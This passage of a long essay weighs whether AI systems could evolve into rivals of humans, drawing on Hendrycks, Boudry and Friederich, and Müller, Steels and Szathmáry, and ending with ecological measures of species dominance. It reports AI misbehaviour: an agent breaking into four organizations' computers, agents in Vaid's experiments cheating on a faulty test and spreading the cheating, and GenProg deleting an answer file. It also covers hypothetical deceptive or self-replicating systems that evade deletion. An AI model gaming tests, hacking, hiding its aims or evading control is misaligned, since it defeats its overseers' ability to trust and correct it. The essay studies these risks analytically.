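If AI systems are tools, their power belongs to the people who use them, and there is no machine side. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. They argue that the danger comes from power rather than intelligence itself, and that people can limit how much power they give to machines. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

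Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take a similar position in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that a large model, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, lets people use information that other people have accumulated. On this view, asking what a model wants makes little more sense than asking what a library wants.

Arbel and colleagues offer the best answer to the tool view. A person who asks an agent to organize a poetry reading leaves it to choose the venue, draw up the guest list and deal with clashing dates. The user delegated the task to avoid these decisions, and no human makes or reviews them. They argue that the simplest description is that the AI decided, whether or not it is conscious. They compare agents to employees, who can do things their employer did not want and could not have foreseen. Similarly, the OpenAI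 agent that broke into the computers of four organizations used power in a way that no user intended, as far as anyone has reported.

The comparison with markets also raises a problem for the tool view, because people can lose control of a social technology without anyone else gaining it. Markets have no aims of their own, yet no single trader can set the price of wheat, and governments that try often fail. The tool view still describes the million conversations well, because the company can withdraw the model from all of them. It would no longer fit if withdrawing the model caused a disaster, or if the agents had money and servers that people could not take away.

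### Holding a position together

Even if many AI agents had aims of their own, they might not be on one side, but humans aren't either. Humans cleared most of Europe's forests without ever deciding to as a group. Farmers cleared their own fields, and kings fought over the land. Whichever king won, humans still decided what happened to the forests, because all the contenders were human.

A divided population of machines could hold a dominant position in the same way, provided that whatever they won stayed under machine control. Suppose two trading agents compete for a city's spare electricity. If the winner's profits go to shareholders, who can replace the agent next week, people are still in charge. If either agent would spend its profits on more servers for itself, people lose the electricity whichever one wins. The machines need similar resources and the power to decide how to use them,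 but they do not need a common plan.

Unity may nevertheless matter more for machines than it did for humans, because people can use some AI systems against others, whereas wolves could not ally with one human tribe against another. Boudry expects people to use domesticated AIs to hunt down any that run wild. In the Alignment Forum exchange, Drexler argued that it is harder for AIs to collude when there are more of them and they are designed to differ. Machines might also exploit human divisions by finding human allies. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with perhaps a thousand Spaniards and many thousands of local allies.

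Agents with identical weights can still be opponents. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house each use an instance of the same model to negotiate. Each instance tries to get the best price for its own client, so the two work against each other. Arbel and colleagues call such goals indexical. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If the model's goal were instead a particular state of the world, no matter who brought it about, all its instances could work toward it without communicating.

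Machines might also recognize each other. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models can often tell which family of models they are talking to, especially when it is their own. They also adapt, for example by adjusting to a partner's abilities or tailoring answers to a model that judges them. These adaptations help with the task and are not evidence of loyalty to other models.

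### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents pick up behavior from each other, as Vaid showed with programming problems that contained a faulty test. The test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

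Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' code and marked it as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

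Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and none of the code was labeled. Over three rounds, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

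These shared habits spread without any change to the weights, but they are not evidence of a shared interest. An agent that cheated got its own code past the test and gained nothing when a neighbor did the same. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because it acts as permission and because it gives them a method that works where honest code always fails. Neither explanation requires agents to care about each other. In one team experiment, a single warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84.

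Not every model picked up the habit. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The habit also faded quickly outside the conversation where an agent had picked it up. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

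Researchers looking for a shared interest would have to test whether agents accept a worse result on their own task to help other agents get around a human restriction. Vaid's agents never faced that choice. But habits can have large effects without a shared interest, as they did when the farmers cleared the forests. If agents learned from each other to exceed their limits on spending or computing power, people could gradually lose control of those resources without any agreement among the agents.

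## Are AI systems evolving in the way that produces rivals to humans?

AI systems already evolve, in a minimal sense. They differ from one another, people copy some of them more than others, and the copies inherit the traits that made the originals popular. But people still decide which systems get copied, as they do when they breed dogs or wheat, and evolution under human control has not produced rivals to humans. Most of the disagreement is about how long people will keep that control.

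The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual test for natural selection in 1970. As Boudry and Friederich present it, a population has to meet three conditions:

1. Variation: its members differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring tend to be alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

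The three conditions don't require DNA or even life. The base model in the hospital example and the models people built from it could easily meet all three. The medical and coding models differ, users may download one more often than the other, and models built from the popular one will probably be popular too. This also partly meets Hull's requirement that a species be something that evolves.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development as a whole meets the conditions for natural selection, and that people should worry about the result. He expects plenty of variation because armies, companies and private users will want different agents. He interprets heredity broadly as "retention", which only requires each version to resemble the one before. Engineers who train a model from random weights usually reuse earlier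 designs, data and training tasks, so traits carry over even though no weights do. He compares this to Microsoft replacing its Internet Explorer browser with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait in a population changes from one generation to the next. It divides the change into selection, which occurs when some members leave more copies than others, and transmission, which occurs when copies differ from their originals. Suppose two models score 2 and 4 on a scale of reluctance to be switched off, for an average of 3. Users replace them with three copies of the first and one of the second. If the copies are exact, the average falls to 2.5, entirely through selection. If engineers also train every copy until its score drops by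 1, the average falls to 1.5, and transmission accounts for two thirds of the change.

The equation would also hold if users had preferred the stubborn model. It shows that evolution is under way but not which traits will become more common, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument about which traits competition favors.

### Why competition might reward selfishness

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Such behavior can spread among animals without any malice. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow them both. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner.

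Hendrycks expects companies to hand more and more work to AI agents because agents are cheaper, and to stop checking the work after months without a serious mistake. They will then set vaguer goals and give agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back will lose business. Hendrycks argues that among agents with this much freedom, the less scrupulous will do better. An agent willing to break the law when it can avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Once agents help build the next generation of agents, people will have less influence over what that generation is like.

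Another of his examples does not need an unscrupulous agent. Managers will drop an AI system that is easy to switch off more readily than one that has become part of a company's daily operations, so systems that are hard to remove will accumulate although nobody wanted them to. This is plausible because it already happens with ordinary software. Banks still run decades-old programs because replacing them is risky. But those programs have not developed goals of their own, and being hard to remove does not by itself make a system a competitor.

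Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was much harder to understand, and language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. Developers gave up transparency in return for performance, which is good evidence that competition can reduce a property people value. But it doesn't show that competition makes AI systems selfish, because AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue.

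### Clear and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that this shows little. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed placing evolving populations on several scales, from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. In a clear case, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes have small effects on success, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Slime molds are marginal because they lack a clear divide between generations and between reproductive cells and the rest of the body. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply but do not mutate.

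In animals and plants, many of the small variations that selection works on come from errors in copying DNA. These errors occur no more than about once per ten billion DNA letters each time a cell copies its DNA. A copied file of an AI model's weights normally has no errors, so most variation comes from changes engineers make to the model afterward.

Developers also copy features from competitors. This horizontal copying mixes the lineages, and Boudry and Friederich argue that it somewhat weakens selection. If a rival can copy a useful feature within weeks, the lineage that invented it gains little. They acknowledge, however, that bacteria also swap genes and still evolve. Horizontal copying makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it does not make the traits that spread any safer.

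The size of the changes matters more. Natural selection mostly changes a population in small steps, each of which has to work. Engineers can abandon a design and start again because they have some idea of what a different one will do. They use this foresight both to create variants and to choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more important.

Lewontin's conditions apply whether a person or a drought determines which variants survive. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. They say he uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then predicts that they will be selfish because blind selection, in which nobody chooses, has produced selfishness in the wild.

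### Domestication

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon breeders and farmers before he turned to nature, and Boudry and Friederich return to domestication. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and as feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

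Domestication can reverse the effects of blind selection. Aggression may help a wild animal survive, but people tend to kill dogs that attack them, or at least do not breed them, and over many generations this has favored meekness. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous when people want them to be, as with dogs bred to fight. Similarly, an army could select AI systems for killing, and they would be dangerous because the army wanted them to kill.

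Hendrycks anticipated this kind of answer in an appendix, where he rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection. He is right that competition constrains a company's choices, but its effect depends on what customers want and whether they can tell that they are getting it. For example, commercial pressure forces a breeder who sells family pets to produce dogs that do not bite.

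Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and airlines that neglect it suffer. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But unsafe planes endanger the airline's own customers, while the buyer of a trading agent that deceives other traders may profit from the deception. Customer demand alone would therefore protect people less well than it does in aviation, and liability laws and regulation would have to provide the missing protection. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI's many uses make it harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, which fail in a few well-understood ways.

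Domestication might fail if an AI system knew that developers discard selfish systems and hid its selfishness until they released it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what selection was supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, systems would have to become a little more selfish and deceptive in each generation without their designers ever correcting the trend.

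This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that selection would create selfishness from nothing. But selection always works on variants that arise in some other way. A selfish system might arise from a fault in training, or because self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. If developers' tests caught the systems that deceived clumsily but missed those that did it skillfully, people would copy the skillful ones.

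### Breeders and ecosystems

On 20 April 2026, the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, lists trends they think are leading toward such systems, including evolutionary searches for better models and agents that deploy themselves. They suggest that the result could be a major evolutionary transition, of which life has had only seven or eight in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

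They distinguish a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems would be feral, meaning that nobody sets the criteria and the variants that spread are those that are good at spreading.

Digital ecosystems have existed for decades inside closed experiments. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves within a computer's memory and compete for space and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to the April paper, Boudry accepts Tierra as real Darwinian evolution. No human chooses which programs survive, and the programs have evolved into parasites, which exploit other programs to reproduce, and then into parasites of those parasites. Tierra shows that selfish behavior can evolve in software without any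 intelligence or intention. It doesn't show how likely such evolution is outside an experiment designed to produce it.

Tierra's parasites evolved without a target set by people. When people do set a target, programs can evolve to meet it without doing what those people wanted. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by producing variants and keeping those that pass tests. When researchers asked it to repair a sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, it produced a program that deleted the file of correct answers, after which every program got full marks. GenProg was still a domesticated system, and these results, though they look devious, came from its breeders measuring the wrong thing.

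The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that evolves agents, which are programs that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests that version on programming problems. Good agents produce further versions. Since agents are programs, one that is better at programming is also better at improving agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends mainly on its scores in two sets of programming tests that people chose.

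Boudry is right that people control reproduction. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeding program that its owners can end whenever they like. But people no longer write the changes to the agents or look at each one before the next generation begins. The program would become an ecosystem if the agents also obtained their own computing power and no longer needed a good test score to be copied. Allowing this would be a decision about how to run the system and would not require a scientific breakthrough.

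### Selecting for cleverness

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reproduces a diagram of their reasoning. Breeders have selected animals and plants for traits that have no bearing on human control, such as coat color, milk yield or the size of a corn stalk. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because they have more of it.

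Boudry replies that becoming more capable does not make a system want to escape. Chess computers have improved for decades and no grandmaster can beat them now, but they are as easy to switch off as ever. The example supports his point about motives, but a chess program's skill is useless outside chess. The skills developers now want, such as writing software and predicting how people will react, would also help a system evade control if it ever had a reason to.

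The contrast with farm animals is also too sharp because AI developers train and test for obedience, much as breeders selected for tameness in Boudry and Friederich's example of dogs. Developers are selecting for both capability and obedience, so a more capable system will be harder to control only if its obedience fails to keep up. Whether it keeps up depends on how well developers can measure obedience in a system that is getting better at understanding their tests.

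The April paper also objected that Boudry and Friederich assume a central breeder. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Even if its maker selects for docility, later users may select for holding people's attention or getting past filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them for many different traits. A criminal who breeds an AI system for fraud is still a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims.

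This answer distinguishes the categories correctly, but it gives little indication of what would happen if such a system escaped human control. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into their ancestors and are more likely to lick a person than bite one. Feral AI systems descended from commercial chatbots might similarly stay docile, but those descended from a criminal's software would start out good at hiding and breaking into computers.

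Quillette published a version of the essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that even breeding under full human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behavior, and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. Statistics support this concern, since a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce about 300 failures.

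Boudry responded that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behavior for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. But a dog with a hidden flaw can hurt only the people near it, while a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy. Judging by appearance can also favor disguise. Rice farmers who weeded by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognize, and over the centuries some of it came to look very similar to rice. This could happen because the grass reproduced without the farmers' permission, but AI models don't reproduce without human permission.

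Müller and colleagues also warned that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities, including reproduction with inherited changes. Boudry doubts that present models deceive in the relevant sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring when the trick works, whereas fooling a particular user has no effect on a chatbot's future copies.

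His claim is probably right about one conversation, but it is too strong for a series of models. Hendrycks points out that developers reward models for answers that people judge right, so a model can benefit by telling people what they already believe. If developers then build the next version from the model that users liked best, flattery helps a model leave descendants. Flattery is still a domesticated trait, like a spaniel's floppy ears, because it spreads by pleasing people. A trait that spread by preventing people from deleting a model would be far more worrying.

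### When agents direct their own evolution

AI systems that escaped human control might not evolve by blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems would plan their own development, as people now plan the development of crops. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a reason for alarm, because such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve by design, without waiting for helpful mutations to arise by chance.

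Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a lineage whose members each take one of two actions. The environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone, and only members whose action suits the state have offspring. If the first state occurs with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members takes the action suited to that state. If all members take the action suited to the more likely state, the lineage dies out the first time the other state occurs.

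Lo and Zhao measure how badly a lineage is adapted by the growth it loses. If a share f takes the first action, the expected loss in each generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose the first state occurs 80 percent of the time but the lineage splits evenly. The loss is then about 0.19, so the lineage typically shrinks by about 18 percent per generation relative to a perfectly adapted one. If perfectly adapted members start as one in a million, natural selection takes about 72 generations to bring them level with the rest, or about 108 if they start as one in a billion. Selection is slow here because it can only multiply good variants that already exist.

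Agents that learn from experience and pass on what they learn can adapt without waiting for a rare type to spread. They adapt even faster if they also produce several altered versions of themselves, test them, and keep the best, provided their learning is effective enough. But this speeds up progress only toward whatever the tests measure. Lo and Zhao show that if the tests measure the wrong thing, more searching leads agents to the wrong behavior sooner, while their scores keep rising. Natural selection acts on real results, so it can correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

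These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of AI systems, but they suggest that foresight is a poor guarantee of safety. Self-improving systems could move quickly toward goals that nobody intended, even if Boudry and Friederich are right that such systems would not become selfish the way wild animals did.

Lo and Zhao also compare evolution with a project that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says the agents reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours by trying many approaches and building on the promising ones, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The approaches competed and led to new ones, but the agents did not have to reproduce. People can thus get much of the benefit of evolutionary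 search without creating a population of agents that compete to survive.

### Deleting 95 percent

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect attempt to restrict reproduction selects most strongly for ways around the restriction. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in this way, and pesticides select for resistant insects.

A hypothetical example shows how effective the control would have to be. A company's approved variant of an agent leaves an average of 1.2 copies per cycle, which might be a week. An unapproved variant copies itself wherever it can. Defenders delete 95 percent of its copies in each cycle, but each survivor leaves 30 new ones. Each copy therefore leaves an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 copies, so the unapproved variant multiplies faster than the approved one.

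The ratio of unapproved to approved copies grows by a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 per cycle. If there is one unapproved copy for every million approved copies at the start, the two variants will be equal in number after about 62 cycles, because 1.25^62 is roughly a million. The unapproved variant would be easy to overlook for most of that time, since after 40 cycles there would still be fewer than one unapproved copy for every hundred approved ones. If defenders deleted 97 percent of its copies, each copy would leave an average of 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 surviving copies, and the variant would die out. To make it die out, defenders would have to delete more than 29 of every 30 copies, or about 96.7 percent.

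The example assumes that both variants always have enough computers to keep growing. A million approved copies would become about 80 billion by cycle 62, so in practice they would run short long before then. If the shortage affected both variants equally, the unapproved one would still catch up in 62 cycles. If it had to steal computing power while the company paid for the approved variant's, it might never catch up.

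Whether a line of copies survives also depends on luck, which averages don't show. If defenders find each copy independently of the others, a line that starts from a single copy dies out about 97 times in 100, usually because they delete that copy in the first cycle. A hundred separate escapes would still have about a 95 percent chance of founding at least one lasting line. But if one security update could remove every copy at once, the deletions would not be independent and the variant would be much easier to eliminate.

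Above all, the example assumes that neither side changes. Suppose a mutant appears that defenders catch only 90 percent of the time. It leaves 3 copies on average, twice as many as the rest of the unapproved population. Resistance evolves through this kind of advantage, which would take the mutant from one in a million of that population to about half of it in about 20 cycles. Defenders can also improve. Raising the deletion rate from 95 to 97 percent at cycle 40 would make the original variant decline.

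### How near, and how bad

Both sides think it would be dangerous to let AI systems reproduce and compete without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over reproduction. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

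Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree about how close this is. The April paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was instead that people knew before 2020 how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They added that current AI systems have copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions to do so.

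A feral population of AI systems would need to do more than copy itself. Its members would also have to differ in ways that their copies inherited, and to keep finding computing power for generations while people tried to remove them. Neither side reports a population of AI systems that has done this outside a closed experiment, so Boudry's argument is stronger for the present. But the remaining obstacles are mostly practical, and AI systems are improving quickly at the relevant skills, so this may change within the next few years.

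Müller and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is a reason to act, because the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry answers that precaution can do harm too. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of blood clots, although by his account the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused. He concedes that the case for precaution is stronger when a disaster would be irreversible. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would also do little harm, since few legitimate uses of AI depend on them.

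Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, tried to make the question measurable. They would have assessors look at the whole agent system, including its saved notes and tools, and check it for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist and pass to later versions.
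- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, whether test scores, sales or success in avoiding deletion.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent. These records would be more reliable than the voluntary ones Laufer and colleagues had to use. But the five properties are a checklist and do not show how close a system is to spreading out of control. The invented example suggests that regulators could also measure how many surviving copies each unapproved copy leaves on average. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections, and in both cases the danger begins when it rises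 above 1.

The other disagreement is about what would happen if AI systems did go feral. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits in a footnote that humans are an exception, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. But he thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than those hunters, because it would have to compete with domesticated AI and not just "large and dumb animals".

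The defense then depends on domesticated AI systems matching the feral ones in capability and staying obedient while people select them for still greater capability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that this would happen. The comparison with parasites is more reassuring for now. Feral AI would need the power stations and chip factories that people run, so a strain that destroyed its hosts would destroy itself. But a parasite can do great harm without killing off its hosts or being cleverer than they are. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behavior of mammals although it has no brain.

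## In what sense are humans the dominant species now?

Humans have changed the living world more than any other species in recent times, and they usually win when they compete with other large animals for land. By number or weight, they are dominant only among mammals, where they share the position with cattle.

These claims use "dominant" in different senses. Dominance by abundance means making up a large share of the individuals, mass or energy use in a community, which is the set of species living in one place. Dominance by impact means shaping the conditions under which the rest of the community lives. Dominance by control means getting one's way when others have conflicting aims.

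Writers on AI often mix these senses. Boudry and Friederich call humans the most dominant species on Earth. They cite one fact about abundance, that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, and one about control, that the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions.

### Measuring abundance

Ecologists usually start from relative abundance. If a plot of land j contains n_ij individuals of species i and n_j individuals of all species, the relative abundance of species i is

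p_ij = n_ij / n_j.

For grasses and herbs, which are hard to count individually, ecologists often use the share of ground that each species covers. In *Nighttime warming enhances drought resistance of plant communities in a temperate steppe*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2016) called a species dominant if its average share was above 5 percent, subordinate if it was between 1 and 5 percent, and rare if it was below 1 percent. The grassland they studied in Inner Mongolia had 5 dominant species, 11 subordinate and 32 rare.

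Another rule defines the dominant species as the smallest group that together makes up half of all individuals. In *Understanding different dominance patterns in western Amazonian forests*, Matas-Granados, Draper and colleagues (2023) added up each tree species' relative abundance across all plots, ranked the species by their totals, and counted down from the top until they reached half of the overall sum. In forest that never floods, 106 species were dominant, about 4 percent of those present. *Amazon tree dominance across forest strata* reports that 227 species account for more than half of all trees over 10 centimeters thick across the whole Amazon.

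The two rules can disagree. In a forest of 100 equally common species, each has a share of 1 percent, so none is dominant by the 5 percent rule, but 50 are dominant by the other rule because it takes that many to make up half the trees. Dominance also depends on scale. Matas-Granados and colleagues found that dominant tree species were usually either crowded together in a few places or thinly spread over many.

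Some ecologists combine several measures of dominance. Dai, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Are dominant plant species more susceptible to leaf-mining insects?*, used an importance value, which for a grass is the average of its shares of individuals, of occurrences across plots, and of ground cover. A grass with shares of 40, 20 and 30 percent would score 30 percent. Plants with high scores were more likely to have insect larvae living inside their leaves, so abundance can also make a species an easier target.

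### Dominant species and keystone species

Ecologists are interested in abundance partly because they expect abundant species to have large effects. According to the ecologist Philip Grime's mass ratio hypothesis, the plants that produce the most living matter largely determine how an ecosystem functions, such as how much carbon it absorbs. This is plausible because a grass that grows most of the leaves in a meadow also does most of the photosynthesis.

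But an abundant species may have little effect on its neighbors. LaPlante and Souza (2018), in *Plant dominance in a subalpine montane meadow*, studied a Colorado meadow where a grass and a cinquefoil were the most common plants. They clipped one or the other to the ground every two weeks for three summers, and the diversity of the remaining plants did not change. Meadows where one of the two dominated had fewer other species than meadows where they were equally common. LaPlante and Souza think the physical environment was probably responsible, not the two plants, although soil nitrogen and temperature did not explain it.

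Rare species can also have large effects. The ecologist Robert Paine introduced the term "keystone species" in 1969, after he removed the sea stars from a stretch of shore in Washington State and mussels crowded out many of the other animals. Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists struggle to get a grip on keystone species* (2024) recounts that by the 1990s people were using the term so loosely that a group of ecologists met in Hawaii to agree on a definition. They decided that a keystone species has a large effect on its community, and a much larger one than its abundance would suggest. In *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (Power, Tilman and colleagues, 1996), dominant species are instead the most abundant ones, which often have large effects because there is so much of them.

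Power and colleagues measured the difference with an index called community importance. In the version that Loiselle, Proulx and Pellerin (2025), in *Adapting the concept of functionally dominant species for observational data*, start from, it is

CI = (t_A − t_B)/t_A × 1/(r_A − r_B).

Here t is some feature of the community, such as the number of other species, and r is the relative abundance of the species in question. Site A has the species, and site B is usually a place where researchers have removed it, so r_B is zero. Suppose a sea star makes up 2 percent of the animals on a shore, and removing it cuts the number of other species from 20 to 10. That is a loss of half, and 0.5 divided by 0.02 gives a score of 25. A grass that makes up half of a meadow and whose removal halves plant growth scores 1, because its effect is proportional to its abundance. A negative score means that t is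 higher when the species is absent.

Ecologists have not agreed on how high a species must score to count as a keystone species. Loiselle and colleagues compared 37 wetlands around a lake in Quebec and looked for species whose scores were too extreme to be due to chance. Twelve plants had a disproportionate effect on the number of plant species. Only three of the twelve were among the five most common plants in their type of wetland, and all three were associated with fewer plant species.

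### Ants that are everywhere and ants that hold the food

Ant researchers measure a species' numbers and its control of food separately, which makes it easy to see when a species has one without the other. For *Dominance in a ground-dwelling ant community of banana agroecosystem*, Carval, Cotté and colleagues (2016) set 54 traps in a banana field in Martinique to find out which ants were present, and put tuna and honey on 60 tiles to find out which ants could hold food against rivals. They counted a species as controlling a bait if there were more than 20 ants on the tile and the species was either alone or at least twice as numerous as the next.

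Carval and colleagues classed the tropical fire ant, *Solenopsis geminata*, as dominant and another ant, *Pheidole fallax*, as subdominant because the fire ant controlled a larger share of the baits it visited, 43.5 percent compared with 20 percent. *Pheidole fallax* was far more common, appearing in 97 percent of the daytime traps with an average of 23 ants per trap, while the fire ant appeared in 30 percent with an average of less than one.

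However, *Pheidole fallax* visited 70 percent of all baits and the fire ant only 21 percent. Multiplying visits by success shows that *Pheidole fallax* controlled more baits overall, about 14 percent compared with about 9 percent for the fire ant, even though it was less likely to control any particular bait it visited. Control can therefore mean either winning most conflicts over a resource or holding most of that resource.

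People who study animal behavior use "dominance" differently, to mean rank among members of one group. A hen outranks another if it can regularly make the other give way. In primates, according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, allies can raise an animal's rank and so improve its access to mates. An individual can strive for this kind of rank, but a species can be dominant in its community without striving for anything. Altman's remark about two species that both want to be the dominant one treats species as if they were individuals competing for rank.

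### The human share of life

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is the standard census of living matter. It measures each group by the carbon it contains, because water content varies so much between organisms. All life contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants account for about 450 billion, bacteria for 70 billion and animals for 2 billion, including 0.06 billion for humans.

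Humans make up about 0.01 percent of life by weight. They would have to weigh more than 450 times as much as they do to pass the 5 percent mark. A single species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much as humanity, and so do the world's termites. Many of the census figures are rough, and the figure for bacteria could be off by a factor of ten, but no plausible correction would bring humans close to 5 percent.

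The result changes when humans are compared only with other mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) uses newer estimates, in which humans make up 36 percent of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent. Humans and their animals therefore account for 95 percent, rather than the 96 percent estimated earlier.

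| Compared with | Humans | Humans and livestock |
|---|---|---|
| All life | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| All animals | 3% | 8% |
| Vertebrates, including fish | 7% | 18% |
| Mammals | 36% | 95%, including pets |

The choice of comparison group can make a figure misleading. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, puts humans and domesticated animals at 99 percent of vertebrate mass. That count must leave out fish, which, according to the 2018 census, weigh more than four times as much as humans and livestock combined.

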